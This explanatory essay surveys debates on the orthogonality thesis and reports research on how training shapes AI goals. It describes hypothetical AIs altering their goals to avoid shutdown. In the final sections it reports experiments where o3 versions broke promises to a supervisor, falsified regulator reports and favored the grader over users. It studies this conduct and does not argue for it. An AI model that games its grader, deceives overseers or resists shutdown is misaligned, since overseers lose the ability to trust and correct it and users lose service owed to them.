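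Bostrom called this tendency "goal-content integrity" and listed four exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. People also sometimes change their goals knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't feel much for the child yet.

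Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explored how the need for trust could lead an AI to change its own goals. In their opening story, a paperclip maximizer realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would not believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier for them to check.

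Changing an AI's goal can serve its old goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a 10 percent chance of surviving unchanged and would then make a billion paperclips, for an expected total of 100 million. If changing its goal would guarantee its survival and it would then make 500 million, it should choose the change. According to Miller and colleagues, such changes usually make sense only if the AI expects to do better by its current goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe.

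A series of bargains like this can reverse the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that joins forces with a thumbtack maximizer, and both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it accepted each change willingly. Its first rewrite could have ruled out later changes that were bad by the original goal, but its partner might then have trusted it less.

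Armstrong also considers many equally advanced AIs that compete at the edge of survival and fail to coordinate. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to influencing other AIs. They would have converged on whatever goal wins allies and resources, which need not be a good one.

Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis says that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in any environment, while the weak thesis says that each combination is possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong thesis. They don't count against Armstrong's restricted thesis, which claims only that such agents can exist. They somewhat weaken his argument against convergence, because agents will not always try to keep their goals. But none of the AIs in these cases changes its goal because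 it has discovered that paperclips are worthless.

### Wei Dai's objection

An objection posted under Armstrong's 2012 draft did involve such a discovery. It came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. Dai suggested that an AI might need "philosophical ability", meaning skill at solving confusing problems that are hard to formalize, to improve itself beyond some level. If that ability also reliably leads agents to decide that one particular goal is right, all agents above that level will share the goal.

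Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) helps explain why an AI might need this ability. An agent that calculates with a fixed set of starting probabilities can never realize that those probabilities are wrong, whereas people have repeatedly revised their ideas about probability and decision-making. In the exchange with Armstrong, Dai pointed out that humans can use philosophy to improve how they make decisions, and also tend to use it to choose their goals. Animals and existing narrow AIs do neither, so perhaps one ability explains both. Philosophers also dislike arbitrariness, so an ultimate philosopher might reject every goal as arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain.

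Armstrong first replaced "philosophical ability" with "mathematical ability" and asked why Dai's version should be any more plausible. After looking at Dai's essay, he gave three replies:

- Some systems of mathematical axioms are inferior because they contradict themselves, but it does not follow that one system is the best.
- Much philosophical progress resembles progress in mathematics, in that it works out the consequences of assumptions.
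- All the progress seems to concern how to make better decisions given a goal, and none of it concerns how to have better goals.

If the last reply is correct, an AI could have all the philosophical ability it needs without moving towards any particular goal. A moral realist would dispute that reply, because many people regard the rejection of slavery as progress about what to value. But Dai's own essay gives Armstrong some support, since Dai wrote that objective truth in ethics either does not exist or is much harder to find than in some other areas of philosophy.

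Armstrong conceded that nobody knows enough about the nature of philosophy to rule out Dai's possibility, and that the argument provided "some small evidence" for convergence. He still thought convergence very unlikely, and Dai considered that claim too strong. Armstrong said he would work out whether to include the argument in the paper, but the published version thanks Dai without discussing it.

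Part of the disagreement was about whether an agent can improve its reasoning while keeping the same goal. Another commenter argued that it can, because the agent may predict that a better way of making decisions will serve its existing goal. Dai replied that an agent limited to such changes would get stuck with an inferior way of making decisions, which would make it worse at cooperating with some other agents.

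Dai has since discussed with Forethought whether AIs' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. A wide and lasting gap would be evidence against the 2012 suggestion, at least up to the level of ability that AIs had reached without much philosophical competence.

### Could a general intelligence leave its goals unquestioned?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raised a related problem about the meaning of "intelligence". The standard argument that AI threatens human existence has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater,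 to escape human control, and such an AI could reflect on its goals. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal without questioning it. If they are right, the two premises do not support the conclusion.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A program that thinks only about Go is like the soldier and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it must look beyond the board and realize, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop there, before it realized that some things are more important than winning at Go.

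A general who gives up a battle to win the war has changed an instrumental goal to serve a more important one, as a paperclip maximizer does when it changes suppliers. The comparison therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that highly intelligent agents would come to share one morality.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agreed that a superintelligence could consider moral statements, but denied that it would have to accept them. More intelligence does not make an agent more likely to believe a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether a Go-playing AI would accept that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the AI may correctly reject the statement. If it means "violates more of the Ten Commandments", the AI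 can accept the statement without changing its plans, since its goal has nothing to do with the commandments.

Reflecting on a goal also requires some standard of comparison. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips, and which considers preserving ecosystems instead, will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an AI could not rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal, and it had been making them only until it found something worthier. He admitted this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes an AI can have a stable final goal like paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

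Häggström wrote that his reasoning would fail only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He was skeptical of it but thought it deserved a probability above zero. Even if it is true, it might not protect us. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, a moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

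Armstrong, who commented on drafts of both papers, suggested to Häggström that the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order are two ends of a range. An AI that revises its goal could settle on most of the possible goals according to the orthogonality thesis, but on only one according to the Tall Order. If the truth lies in between, designers would have less freedom to choose an AI's goal, and would need to give it a starting goal close enough to a good one that it could settle on.

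Armstrong's definition of superhuman AI largely avoids the charge of switching between two kinds of intelligence. The definition is general, since it covers all or almost all tasks, but it does not specify the AI's goals. An AI that meets it should be able to write better moral philosophy than any person, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might do so to earn money for making them.

Müller and Cannon could reply that people can revise their goals for good reasons, so an AI that cannot do this is not fully general. If Armstrong counts this as a necessary task, his definition excludes the paperclip maximizer from the start. The words "almost all" allow him to leave that task out, but whether an AI could lack this one ability and still have all the others depends on how minds work, not on his definition. But refusing to call the machine intelligent would not make it safer. As Arbital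 points out, a machine that can enclose a star to capture its energy is just as powerful whatever we call it.

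## Does showing that such agents are possible tell us what AI will want?

If Armstrong's constructions work, a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but we still wouldn't know how many of the AIs people actually build will have bad ones. Sasha Cooper made this the main complaint of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on May 1, 2022. Cooper worried that effective altruists were using an argument that hostile AI is possible as if it showed that hostile AI is likely.

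Cooper separated three claims that people run together:

- Almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. Since very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, AI is almost certain to be unfriendly.

Bostrom and Armstrong argued for the first claim. Cooper thought their language encouraged readers to believe the others. Readers can take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. Cooper accepted that Armstrong probably meant only that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

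Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied to Cooper that this reading was unfair and that anyone who reads the phrase that way does not know what "constraint" means. Byrnes is right about the word. A town may put no constraint on the color of its houses, and nearly all of them may still be white. But Cooper was concerned with what non-experts believed, since they were choosing careers and donations based on those beliefs.

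The evidence that people misunderstood the thesis is thin. In Cooper's first poll, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Someone pointed out that they might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other. Cooper reworded the poll, and 10 of 13 people then chose answers about theoretical possibility. But an early commenter had called the statistical answer "clearly false", which may have discouraged others from choosing it. Cooper was also unsure, guessing that somewhere between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who knew the thesis misread it.

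### Possible but rare

Cooper also objected that Armstrong argued only against the extreme view that all superintelligences would share a small set of goals. This is a little unfair, since Armstrong also argued against the weaker claim that superintelligences could not have certain large categories of goals. But both claims are about what people could build rather than what they probably will build, so intelligence and goals could be strongly related even if both claims are false.

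Suppose that developers build 1,000 AIs, half of them highly intelligent, with these invented results:

| | Cares about people | Does not care about people |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 100 | 400 |
| Highly intelligent | 490 | 10 |

All four combinations exist, so all four are possible. But 98 percent of the highly intelligent AIs care about people, compared with 20 percent of the others, and the correlation between intelligence and caring is about 0.79, where 1 is perfect. If the two numbers in the bottom row were swapped, all four combinations would still exist, but only 2 percent of the highly intelligent AIs would care about people. Armstrong's thesis is compatible with either result.

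An argument from the number of possible minds has the same gap. Arbital considers the 2^1,000,000 minds that a million bits could describe. A claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true, which is a reason to expect that they include a brilliant paperclip maximizer. But the argument gives no information about which of these minds people will build, because, as Byrnes pointed out, programmers do not pick programs at random.

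Cooper's most important reason for thinking that intelligence and good goals might go together in practice is what programmers intend. Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and if such an AI is not much harder to build than any other, most AIs will be of that kind. Cooper also suggested that an AI might be unable to model social behavior well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility, and that intelligence exposes conflicts between goals. As a child, Cooper wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, but gave up the plan after realizing that nobody could do both. If more intelligent agents find more such conflicts, they may end up with a narrower range of goals, unless they acquire new ones as quickly.

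Cooper did not claim to know how likely these possibilities are. Some relationships between how people build AI and what it wants would also be unwelcome. Bostrom thought that simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be easier to give an AI than human values. If so, the way people build AI may favor those simple goals.

Several people answered Cooper that nobody should rest the case for worrying about AI on orthogonality alone. The case also needs, for example, instrumental convergence and reasons to think that developers will have trouble specifying or instilling the goals they intend. Armstrong would have agreed, since he told designers that the thesis was mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals. That warning is useful to a developer who has no other plan for making an AI safe, but the thesis cannot settle whether another plan will work.

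### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

A goal might be possible for a highly intelligent agent but very awkward to combine with high intelligence. This would make the goal rarer, so Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong forms of the thesis also matters for how likely an AI is to have a given goal. The weak form, as Arbital gives it, says that some possible agent pursues paperclips, because making paperclips is a problem that an agent can solve. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in how it thinks about itself.

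Imagine a superintelligence that makes paperclips only because aliens pay it to, and another that wants paperclips for their own sake. According to the strong form of the thesis, the second can be at least as good at making them as the first. The strong form would be false if the second could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this made it worse at planning, although the weak form might still be true.

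The test also excludes goals that are hard for everyone. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much the aliens paid, so an agent that wants this and fails is no evidence against the thesis. But under Arbital's test, any special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips, or in building successors that want them, counts against the thesis. If a paperclip maximizer had such a difficulty and an agent devoted to all sapient life did not, the strong form would be wrong.

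Arbital argues that an intelligent paperclip maximizer would do research even without curiosity, because if we can see that research would lead to more paperclips, the maximizer can see it too. This is a reply to the objection that a maximizer without curiosity would be at a disadvantage, since it would study wire and neglect electromagnetism while a curious rival discovered better machines.

### Three objections to the strong form

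The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Orthogonality is expensive* that keeping an AI's goals separate from its general ability takes a great deal of computation. An AI with a replaceable utility function, Armstrong's easiest case, has to predict and score the results of each possible action. Many systems avoid this work by learning directly which actions succeed. They are like a driver who knows the way to the hospital by heart. That driver is faster than one who works out each route from a map, but has learned little that would help in finding the airport.

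An AI that learns in this way may also ignore facts that do not affect its reward, so it may lack the knowledge it needs if its designers later give it a new goal. This weakens those of Armstrong's methods that change an existing AI's goal, such as the imagined surgery on the charity worker. It does not weaken the strong form, because designers could train an AI to make paperclips from the start. Millidge makes the same point in the essay, which is about AIs that can switch goals while running, not about which goals designers can choose. Language models are also more flexible than the hospital driver. As one reader replied, they can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which covers most of what people want.

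A second objection is that competition may favor some goals over others. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality. But among agents that compete and improve themselves, lumpenspace expects those whose goals favor intelligence itself to have an advantage. Unlike a rival that simply wants to become more capable, a paperclip maximizer must keep translating "paperclip" into its new picture of the world as it learns more physics, and must refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips.

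Human history gives the argument some support. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and a wish for status, and lumpenspace thinks intelligence turned these into cosmology, rockets and category theory. If our goals changed so much as our abilities grew, an AI's might too.

One reader of the essay doubted that selection favors intelligence so reliably, since ants are very successful without much of it. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, selection might favor huge numbers of simple agents. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is a fair answer about ants, but less so about programs, which could change much faster.

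A larger problem is that a paperclip maximizer has strong reason to become more capable as long as it has rivals. It could behave like an agent that values intelligence for its own sake, and devote its resources to paperclips only after winning. Lumpenspace accepts that a single AI might win early and lock in a stupid goal, but expects that it would still need great intelligence to stay in control. The difficulty of translating a goal into new concepts would count against the strong form if paperclips were especially hard to translate. But an AI that protects people must also keep track of what counts as a person, and one that pursues intelligence must keep track of what counts as intelligence. The rest of the argument is about which goals survive competition, which the strong form doesn't cover.

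A third objection starts from biology. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that knowledge and values evolved together and that neither can function without the other. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both judging the taste to be bad and predicting that the berry is poisonous. Without values to direct its attention, an animal would have to consider every possible consequence of every possible action.

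That would be an impossible task, as Heylighen shows with chess. A player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this problem by predicting what a person would plausibly write next, and so take on human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to maximize paperclip production will therefore not suggest using people as raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

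An intelligent agent needs some way of deciding what is relevant, but it need not be a human way. Chess programs beat every human player by concentrating on moves that help them win, and have no other values. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to notice whatever matters for making paperclips. Heylighen also says that language models need safeguards against people who ask for help with making bombs. If a model's knowledge brought good values with it, those safeguards would be unnecessary. Heylighen's argument is better read as a reason to expect a model that imitates human writing to pick up many human values. But developers also train models in other ways, which can change what the models pursue.

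### How Armstrong expected the thesis to narrow

Armstrong's 2012 draft included a section, which he later deleted, on a "Bayesian" orthogonality thesis. This thesis says that, as far as anyone knows before building AIs, people could build superintelligences with more or less any goals. He expected it to narrow as researchers learned how AIs work, what tasks people would give them, and whether designers could instil the goals they wanted. He thought that by the time the first AIs were about to be built, it would have "pretty much collapsed", and the likely result would be an AI with either the goals its designers wanted or "specific undesired goals and error modes".

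The section mixes possibility with likelihood in the same way Cooper complained about ten years later. Armstrong expected the range of goals that people should consider likely to collapse, but he still thought it would be possible "in theory" to build an AI with any goal. Research into how developers train AI helps us better estimate the number in each box of the invented table, but those numbers can be small without being zero.

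### What training does to an AI's goals

Research on trained models has begun to identify one of these error modes. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores what a model does, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which of these the model has learned by watching its behavior.

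Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. They then further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

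Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could not finish its coding task without the tool. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version looked very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and it usually broke its word when it believed otherwise. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

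Højmark and colleagues needed the documents to set the grader against someone else. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The team therefore also tested harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. For each feature of style, they measured the gap

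$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers with the feature from a copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other party prefers its opposite, and $q$ is the share from a copy that believes the reverse. If the first copy used double quotes 80 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, the gap would be ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.4. A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's. The logarithm makes it possible to compare a feature that models almost always use with one that they use half the time.

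Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the model had to choose between two other parties. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues checked several possible explanations, including that a later version had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

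This counts against Heylighen's expectation that training makes language models eager to please their users, since these versions of o3 often sided with the grader against users. It also resembles the weakness in Armstrong's gun-wielder design, where the planner aims for the camera's reading rather than for paperclips. But the experiment does not show that o3 had reward as a final goal, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. And because these versions had no safety training, we can infer little from the results about how the finished model behaved.

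Reward-seeking may spread in training because working out what the grader will reward can help on almost any task, whereas a habit like writing tidy code helps only where graders reward it. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training is diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the starting probability, is roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. With invented numbers, if a tenfold drop in the starting probability calls for three times the diversity, a hundredfold drop calls for nine times. The o3 results fit the general idea but do not test this prediction, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run rather than runs of different diversity.

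Training a model to cheat in a particular way can also have a wider effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to exploit flaws in how graders score their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap in the grader's favor on one style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the second, a version of Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that the second model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

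These results all concern which goals a certain kind of training makes common, so they bear on likelihood. Another part of the study comes closer to testing what is possible. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. They told each copy whom to serve, kept the cases in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained it on the result. On short programming tasks, each copy then favored the party it had learned to please. One starting model had acquired three different loyalties, much as one would expect from Armstrong's thesis. However, the model was far less capable than a superintelligence, and the experiment did not prove that these loyalties were final goals.

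The copy meant to please users did less well, still leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks when the two disagreed. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favored the grader, so this copy had more to unlearn. Some goals were therefore harder to instil than others in this model, which Armstrong's thesis allows. The result would count against the thesis only if no method of training could instil loyalty to users. This copy already favored users more than the original did, and during development, longer training on more varied examples had moved it further towards them.
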